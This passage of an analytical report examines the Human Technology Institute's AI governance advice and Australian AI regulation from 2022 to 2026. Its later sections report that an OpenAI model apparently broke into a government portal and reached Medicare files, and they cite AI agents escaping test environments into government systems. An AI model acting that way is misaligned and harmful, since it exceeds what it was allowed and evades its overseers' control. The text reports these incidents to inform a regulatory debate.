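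But the same cases show the objection was partly right. Telstra and Atlassian had more money and expertise than most companies, and both found their first procedures too heavy. HTI seems to have learned from this. The 2024 guide called existing IT risk frameworks "largely unsuited" to AI. The 2026 edition expects many organisations to manage AI risks through existing risk frameworks and says some won't need a dedicated AI committee.

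Davis's own advice has been more modest than the full list of steps. When HTI launched the case studies, he said there was no single right approach and recommended that many businesses start as Telstra did, with an inventory of their data and AI systems and without "getting caught up in the hype" (Human Technology Institute, *HTI launches AI Governance Lighthouse Case Study Series*, 2024). In *AI Governance Operating Model*, Carney and Davis think a company can govern AI project by project at first, but should move to a more structured approach as it spreads AI across its functions and uses it for more ambitious work. This answers the paperwork objection better than calling governance simple, because it helps a company judge when the extra work becomes worth doing.

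### What workers told HTI

Directors hear about AI mainly from managers and suppliers. The Human Technology Institute (HTI) wanted to hear from the people who have to use it, so it commissioned the research firm Essential to study them. Spink led work on the resulting report, *Invisible Bystanders* (2024). Davis commented publicly on the findings, but HTI doesn't name him as an author.

Essential worked with nurses, retail workers and federal public servants between February and April 2024. The Human Technology Institute (2024) said it chose these workers because industry had concentrated on AI's effects on IT staff. The study used in-depth interviews, focus groups and online journals that participants kept for two weeks (Human Technology Institute, 2024). Participants learned about AI during the study and had time to reflect on it and discuss it.

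Most participants felt that employers were imposing AI on them without meaningful consultation. At the start, most knew little about AI or how their industry used it, and had little trust that employers would use it responsibly. One retail worker said that any news came as "a rumour of what's going on". But after deeper discussion, they gave detailed and useful views on the legal, ethical and practical problems of AI at work.

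A qualitative study like this can show how workers reason, but not how many Australians share their views. These workers gave good advice after weeks of learning and discussion, so employers probably wouldn't get advice as good from a ten-minute staff survey.

In UTS's *Workers are invisible bystanders in the adoption of AI*, Davis said HTI's research was further evidence that companies which ignore workers will get "so-so automation", which displaces employees without raising productivity. HTI didn't measure productivity or compare employers that consulted their staff with employers that didn't, so the study can't be evidence for that claim. The claim may well be true, because workers can know things that a software supplier may not, such as which alarms nurses ignore.

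HTI followed up in March 2025 with *Disconnected AI*, a summary for corporate leaders of what consumers and workers expect. According to the report, many workers worried about privacy, surveillance and their jobs, and marginalised consumers used AI less and worried about it more. Three months later Meredith Caldwell, Niels Wouters, Spink and Davis wrote *From Invisible to Involved*, a guide to involving workers at every stage of an AI project, based partly on in-depth interviews. Davis said that few organisations had effective, structured ways of involving workers (Human Technology Institute, 2025).

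The guide also makes a financial case to employers. As Information Age's *How to engage workers in the AI revolution* notes, the guide cites other studies in which organisations that invest "effectively" in AI get back an average of $3.50 for every $1. Because that average leaves out ineffective investments, employers can learn little from it about their own likely return.

### Measuring the return

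HTI has since published a more careful way to assess returns, which the 2026 directors' guide summarises. A company should assess one specific use of AI at a time, such as answering refund questions, and decide in advance what improvement it wants. It should expect costs and benefits to change as a project moves from experiment to integration to wide use. Before the wider rollout, it should test how many of the intended users use the system, how well the system performs, and how much of the improvement turns into value for the organisation (HTI calls this "translation efficiency"). It should also count all the costs, including staff training, quality checks and tokens, the small units of text by which AI suppliers usually charge.

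The guide gives no formula, but the three factors can be treated as percentages and multiplied. Suppose the retailer answers 200,000 enquiries a year and each takes A$6 of staff time, a total of A$1.2 million. The chatbot receives half the enquiries and resolves 70% of those, which frees A$420,000 of staff time. The company puts only half of that time to good use, so the benefit is A$210,000. If the chatbot costs A$170,000 a year to run, check and support, the net gain is A$40,000, a return of about 24%.

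A sales pitch based on the full A$1.2 million would promise a return of about 600%, but the real gain is easily lost. If only 40% of enquiries go to the chatbot, the benefit falls to A$168,000 and the project roughly breaks even. If the chatbot misleads 1% of its 100,000 users and each mistake costs A$50 to put right, the A$50,000 bill cancels the profit. This is what the guide means when it calls value and risk closely connected, though the calculation includes only what the company pays. It leaves out the loss to a customer who never notices that the chatbot wrongly refused her a refund.

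The framework is most useful for reconciling claims that seem to conflict. The guide cites a finding that 80% of organisations had seen no tangible effect on profits from generative AI, and a Deloitte finding that 61% of Australian companies reported better efficiency. Both can be right, because time employees save doesn't become profit until the company does something with it.

### Whether the advice works

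The main lessons in HTI's 2025 review of the programme's first three years are about persuading directors. Directors respond to case studies from their peers, short documents and checklists, and want to know the "delta", meaning what AI requires beyond ordinary good governance. HTI also learned to present governance as a source of value and not only as protection against risk. This is probably sound advice for getting a board's attention, but it fits poorly with the 2023 report's distinction between harm to people and risk to the company.

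The review measures success mostly by reach. AICD shared the 2024 resources with its 52,000 members, and people downloaded them more than 8,000 times in the first week. HTI engaged directly with over 1,000 directors, executives and other professionals. In 2026, Davis said in UTS's *Navigating AI governance* that, according to feedback, the first edition had started structured discussion of AI in thousands of boardrooms. Discussion is a reasonable first aim for a guide, but it does not show that harms such as wrongly refused refunds have become less common.

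HTI's work since 2023 still doesn't show that companies following its advice do less harm or earn more from AI. Telstra's changes made approvals faster, but HTI doesn't report whether the new council catches more or fewer bad projects than the old one did. Atlassian was confident that its shorter form didn't weaken the assessments, but this would need testing to confirm. The 2026 guide cites Boston Consulting Group research in which companies that invested strategically in AI reportedly outperformed slower adopters. But that comparison concerns investment, not governance, and well-run companies may simply be better at both investing and making money.

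Even a basic test would be hard to run using most companies' public reports. Portfolio Adviser's *Boards talking AI but not governing it* cites a global study in which 44% of companies disclosed an AI strategy, but only 13% publicly committed to a recognised governance framework and 2.7% reported a formal register of their AI models. Some companies surely keep registers without saying so publicly. HTI advises and trains organisations, so it could more easily than an outside researcher ask them to count complaints, errors and costs before and after they change their procedures. Someone else should check the results, because HTI would be judging its own advice.

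## Davis and his institute on Australian AI regulation, 2022–2026

HTI's guides are voluntary. Davis has also argued for what the law should require of companies, mostly in texts he wrote with colleagues, especially Santow. Over the same years, the federal government proposed binding rules for high-risk AI, dropped them, and then began drafting new ones.

### A model law for facial recognition

HTI published its first major proposal in September 2022, a few weeks before its official launch. *Facial recognition technology* (Davis, Perry and Santow, 2022) sets out a "model law", an outline from which parliament could draft a bill. The model law covers any company or public body that develops, distributes or deploys facial recognition in Australia. The software might check that people are who they claim to be, identify a stranger in a crowd, or guess someone's age or mood.

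Under the law, whoever builds or deploys a system would first complete an impact assessment and rate each use's risk to human rights as base-level, elevated or high. They would consider where the system operates, what it does, how accurate it is, what decisions people base on it, and whether the people it scans have freely agreed. Letting bank customers log in with their faces would probably get a low rating, while using similar software to watch how employees behave could get a high one.

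Duties would increase with the risk rating. Everyone covered would have to assess the risk, follow extended privacy rules and meet a new, legally binding technical standard. The regulator would keep a public register of the assessments. Elevated-risk uses would face extra requirements, and high-risk uses would be illegal with three exceptions: particular uses authorised by the regulator, genuine research, and uses by police and security agencies under their own rules, which include a "face warrant".

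Companies would rate their own systems, and they would have a reason to rate them too low because a high rating usually means a ban. Davis and his two co-authors partly deal with this by letting the regulator and members of the public challenge a rating. But people can only challenge the rating of a system they know about, and the regulator needs staff to investigate. Davis and his co-authors suggest giving the job to the federal privacy regulator, with more funding.

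The institute's report rejects a moratorium on facial recognition as too blunt. San Francisco's 2019 restrictions barred many police uses of the technology but did not cover other users, while a complete ban would also remove tools that help blind people. Microsoft, which has sold facial recognition software, donated to a UTS programme on responsible technology, and the report acknowledges the gift. A graded law suits a supplier better than a moratorium does, although the proposed law would ban some uses that the supplier's customers might want.

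### Enforcing the laws Australia already has

In June 2023 the federal industry department published a discussion paper on safe and responsible AI. Davis, Farthing and Santow (2023) responded for HTI on 9 August in *Discussion Paper, ‘Safe and responsible AI in Australia’ Submission*. They also made the case to the public in *Do we need a new law for AI?*, which UTS republished from The Conversation.

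In the article, Santow, Davis and Farthing ask why technology companies, which had long treated law as a brake on innovation, suddenly wanted more of it. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had told the US Congress in May 2023 that regulating AI was essential. They thought such calls implied that no law yet applied to AI, which they called "plain wrong". For example, people who give advice on health insurance may not take secret commissions or advise negligently, whether or not they use AI. They thought weak enforcement was much of the problem. Solomon and Davis had also rejected the idea of an AI "wild west" in their May 2023 report.

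The Trivago case supports them up to a point, since the Federal Court needed only ordinary consumer law to decide it. But according to HTI's submission, customers had overpaid by A$38 million, not much less than the A$44.7 million penalty. A company that put its chance of getting caught below 85% would expect to pay less in penalties than its customers lost. Trivago may not have kept all of that money, since booking sites presumably took some. The penalty may therefore have been a better deterrent than the comparison suggests, but a law that regulators rarely enforce still won't deter much.

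The government made a similar point about existing law, without promising an AI statute. A spokesperson for Husic, the industry minister, told Information Age for its article *Australia lagging behind on AI regulation* that AI "is not an unregulated area". That statement is true, but it could be used to argue either for enforcing existing law more strictly or for leaving it unchanged.

In their submission, Davis and colleagues asked the government to work out how existing law applies to AI, fill most gaps with technology-neutral law (law that applies generally, such as privacy or consumer law) and fix poor enforcement. They supported AI-specific rules where general law is inadequate, as with facial recognition. They also recommended a limited Australian AI Act that would define key terms, create an AI Commissioner to advise government and business, and let the minister make rules on how companies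 show that their AI systems are under control.

They advised against copying the EU's draft AI Act but wanted Australians to have equivalent protection. The EU's law requires suppliers to check high-risk systems before selling them, whereas consumer and discrimination law mostly apply after something has gone wrong. Matching Europe's protection would probably take more AI-specific law than their preference for general law implies.

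HTI had a stake in some of what the submission proposed. The submission names HTI as a body that could review earlier proposals for law reform, and HTI was already helping businesses develop the kind of assurance processes it wanted the government to promote.

### Who would owe which duties

Solomon and Davis had argued that the law should regulate uses of generative AI rather than the technology itself, with duties split among developers, deployers and users. The submission lists slightly different groups: researchers, who look for new ways to build or use AI; developers, who turn it into products; and deployers, who use it in ways that affect people.

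One of its examples is a judge who consults software that predicts reoffending before deciding on bail. The developer chose the data and the design, but the court decided to rely on the result, and the judge may give it too much weight. If someone wrongly went to jail, a rule about the software alone would miss the court's share of the responsibility. Davis and colleagues therefore want the law to put checks on the people and organisations behind the decision, and to be stricter when harm is more severe or more likely, as with racial discrimination in a home loan compared with an unwanted soft-drink advert.

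They admit that the categories overlap. An academic who invents a way to identify people by voice, sells it and tests it in a lab belongs to all three. Long supply chains are harder still, because a company may not know that a product it bought contains AI, or which of several developers caused a fault.

### The regulators' symposium

On 21 May 2024 ASIC and HTI brought regulators and other specialists together in Sydney to discuss how far existing law covers AI harms. Davis facilitated a closed discussion among 40 people, then led a public panel with the chair of ASIC and the commissioners responsible for consumer protection, online safety and privacy. According to the Human Technology Institute's *ASIC x UTS* (2024), participants in the closed discussion thought existing law adequately covered 63% of AI harms, if regulators enforced it, and that the other 37% needed major reform or new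 legislation.

The figure is an estimate by invited experts. There is no agreed list of AI harms to count, and the estimate might give trivial and grave harms the same weight. The summary also states that it doesn't represent the views of HTI, ASIC or any participant, so the figure isn't Davis's own.

The participants discussed an invented case in which a lender assesses applicants using another firm's AI tool and data from a broker. The lender doesn't know how the broker got the data, or that attackers have tampered with the data behind the tool. A recent migrant applies for a loan to pay for his daughter's urgent operation, and the tool rejects his application. He suspects discrimination and complains, but even the lender's customer advocate can't find out why it happened. Privacy, credit and discrimination law might all help him in principle, though he would struggle to get the evidence.

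Participants ranked uncertainty about how existing law applies as the biggest barrier to dealing with AI harms, and regulators' lack of resources fifth. This ranking supports HTI's earlier proposal for an AI Commissioner, since an adviser can reduce uncertainty without new offences. But a Commissioner who only advises wouldn't get the man his evidence, because he needs a right to an explanation or a regulator that can demand one.

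### The guardrails, proposed and dropped

In September 2024 the government published a Voluntary AI Safety Standard. Its ten "guardrails" for organisations included testing their systems, keeping records and giving people a way to challenge decisions. A proposals paper released with it set out a nearly identical list that would have been mandatory for high-risk AI. The main difference was the tenth item, which was consulting affected people in the voluntary list and a formal check of compliance in the mandatory one.

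The paper offered three ways to do this: amend existing laws one by one, pass a framework law that works through them, or pass a single AI Act for the whole economy. The framework option was close to what Davis, Farthing and Santow had recommended a year earlier. HTI's submission had concentrated on uses of AI, but the government also wanted the guardrails to cover advanced general-purpose models, because nobody could foresee all their uses.

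In November 2024 a Senate inquiry called for dedicated, economy-wide legislation on high-risk uses of AI, as iTnews' *Gov should regulate 'high-risk' uses of AI, inquiry finds* reported. The Australian Government (2026) had changed its approach by the time it tabled its response on 1 April 2026.

In an interim report of August 2025, the Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, estimated that AI could add about A$116 billion to the economy over a decade. It recommended pausing the mandatory guardrails until the government had finished looking for gaps in existing law, with AI-specific rules as a last resort. Business groups such as the Business Council of Australia also preferred to build on existing law. This position is reasonable because a bank that already has to lend responsibly and without discrimination gains little from a second set of rules on the same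 decision, and a new statute has to define AI without including ordinary software.

On 25 November 2025 the government announced an AI Safety Institute to monitor risks and advise regulators and companies. In a statement from the Human Technology Institute (2025), Davis said that uncertainty about how to use AI safely had put many companies off investing, and that practical guidance would give them confidence. He wanted the new body to draw on the experience of people most at risk when AI goes wrong, and to stay "independent from vested interests". Santow talked more about scams, deepfakes and low public trust, and neither of them mentioned the guardrails.

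A week later the government released its National AI Plan, which left out mandatory guardrails. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales (UNSW), asked in the Science Media Centre's *National AI plan shifts away from 'mandatory guardrails'* (2025) why Australia didn't need new AI regulation if Europe did. He compared AI with social media, which governments began to regulate only after it had harmed many young people. At the National Press Club in February 2026, he asked what made Australia so special that it could enjoy AI's benefits without the new laws other countries were passing, according to UNSW's *‘Dangerously unprepared’* (2026).

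Other academics liked the plan's approach. Lyria Bennett Moses, a law professor at UNSW, told the Science Media Centre that starting with an audit of existing law let the government focus on values such as privacy and fairness while the technology kept changing. Rob Nicholls of the University of Sydney also welcomed the idea of amending existing laws but doubted it would happen. The Treasury had consulted in 2024 on unfair trading and on competition rules that might restrain AI providers, and neither had yet become law.

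Davis's published positions fall between those of Walsh and the Productivity Commission. He agrees with the commission on the order of work and on preferring general law. Like Walsh, he thinks existing law leaves gaps, and he has called for an AI Act and for protection equal to Europe's. The evidence is the 2023 submission and article he wrote with Santow and Farthing. In comments he made alone in November 2025, he supported guidance and an independent institute. Those comments came before the plan, so they can't count as approval of it.

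Nicholls's doubt applies to this middle position too. HTI had complained in its own submission that most recommendations from earlier official reviews hadn't even received a government response. "Existing law first" is sensible if reform follows, but without reform it looks much like doing nothing, and companies still don't know what rules to expect.

### The government changes course in 2026

On 15 July 2026 the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced mandatory national standards for AI. Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* reported that a new Office of AI in his department would draft them, with legislation due in parliament in early 2027. Albanese did not intend to legislate for every possible risk because he thought that would drive investment away. Much of his speech concerned data centres and payment for creative work. Five days later the government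 listed consumer safety priorities that included privacy, safety at work and a digital duty of care, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026). In 2023, Davis, Santow and Farthing had wanted reform to start with privacy.

Parliament set up a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence on 20 August (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, *From patchwork to playbook*, 2026). In September the committee had to deal with the news that an OpenAI model had broken into a government web portal in June. The model entered public and nonpublic files of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, but did not reach sensitive personal data, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Advances Planned AI Safety Regulator After Medicare Access Incident* (2026).

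The committee sent Albanese early advice on 12 October. According to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026), it wanted independent experts inside leading AI companies to report on safety, and it wanted security agencies to get early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised for the breach and said the company would support mandatory reporting of such incidents. The union movement wanted more, and Donnelly (2026), in *AI tech pioneers' fears of AI beyond human control*, called for a licensing regime.

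On 10 November Albanese promised an AI safety regulator. Companies would have to report security incidents and let outsiders evaluate their models, and the regulator could impose "significant penalties", according to Business Standard's *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* (2026). He also accepted every recommendation of a rapid review of the breach, including a new offence for a company that creates a model and doesn't take reasonable steps to stop it doing harm. These measures go well beyond HTI's AI Commissioner, whose job was to advise.

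The joint committee's final report followed later that month, with more than 40 recommendations. The committee backed payment for creators whose work trains AI models and a permanent parliamentary committee on AI, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. It also heard that staff often feel management imposes AI on them, much as nurses and retail workers had told HTI's researchers in 2024, and it recommended earlier consultation. In early December the recommendations were still with the government, and none was law.

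### Regulating uses or regulating models

The Medicare breach is a difficult case for anyone who wants to regulate the uses of AI but not the models themselves. Kwon told the committee that after the breach OpenAI added monitoring so that staff could stop training if a model went online when it shouldn't. This suggests that the model was still in training when it broke in. If so, no customer, such as a bank or hospital, had deployed it, and a regulator would have had no use to assess.

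The EU partly regulates the models themselves. Since August 2025 its AI Act has required suppliers of general-purpose models to document them and publish a summary of the training data. Suppliers of the most powerful models, which the law presumes to include any trained with more than 10^25 operations, must also test for serious risks, reduce them, secure the model and report serious incidents. *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), by the British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, gives a reason for treating such models separately: frontier AI can serve many purposes, while conventional tools perform a specific task. It also cites AI agents that had escaped test environments and got into government systems.

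Rebecca Johnson, an AI ethicist at the University of Sydney, had made a related objection when the National AI Plan came out. She said in the university's *Australia's national AI plan released* (2025) that relying on technology-neutral law for agents that can move money and make decisions at machine speed was like regulating drones with road rules.

A defender of the use-based view can reply that training a model on computers with a route to the internet is itself something a company does, and the law can govern it. Davis, Farthing and Santow gave duties to researchers and developers as well as deployers, so their scheme can apply before a model has any customers. Hacking ability is also not a harm in itself, since a hospital's security team could use the same model to find and repair a flaw. The danger depends on who controls the model, what it can reach and whether anyone is monitoring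 it, and a count of training operations measures none of these. The planned offence of failing to prevent harm fits this view well, because liability would depend on whether the company took reasonable steps.

But a regulator can't judge which precautions are reasonable without knowing what the model can do, which requires testing it before it does damage. Penalties after an incident also depend on someone reporting it, and the public didn't hear about the June breach until September. Requiring independent evaluation and reporting therefore means regulating models in practice, even if a government prefers to regulate uses. HTI's 2023 position is compatible with such rules because it accepts technology-specific law where general law is inadequate, though its example was facial recognition, not frontier models. For lending, hiring or bail, grading risk by use still makes more sense, because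 the harm the same model can do varies greatly with where it is used.

Australia also has limited power over models that companies build elsewhere. The joint committee's idea of making early access a condition of training in Australia would give security agencies some leverage, but only over companies that want to train there.
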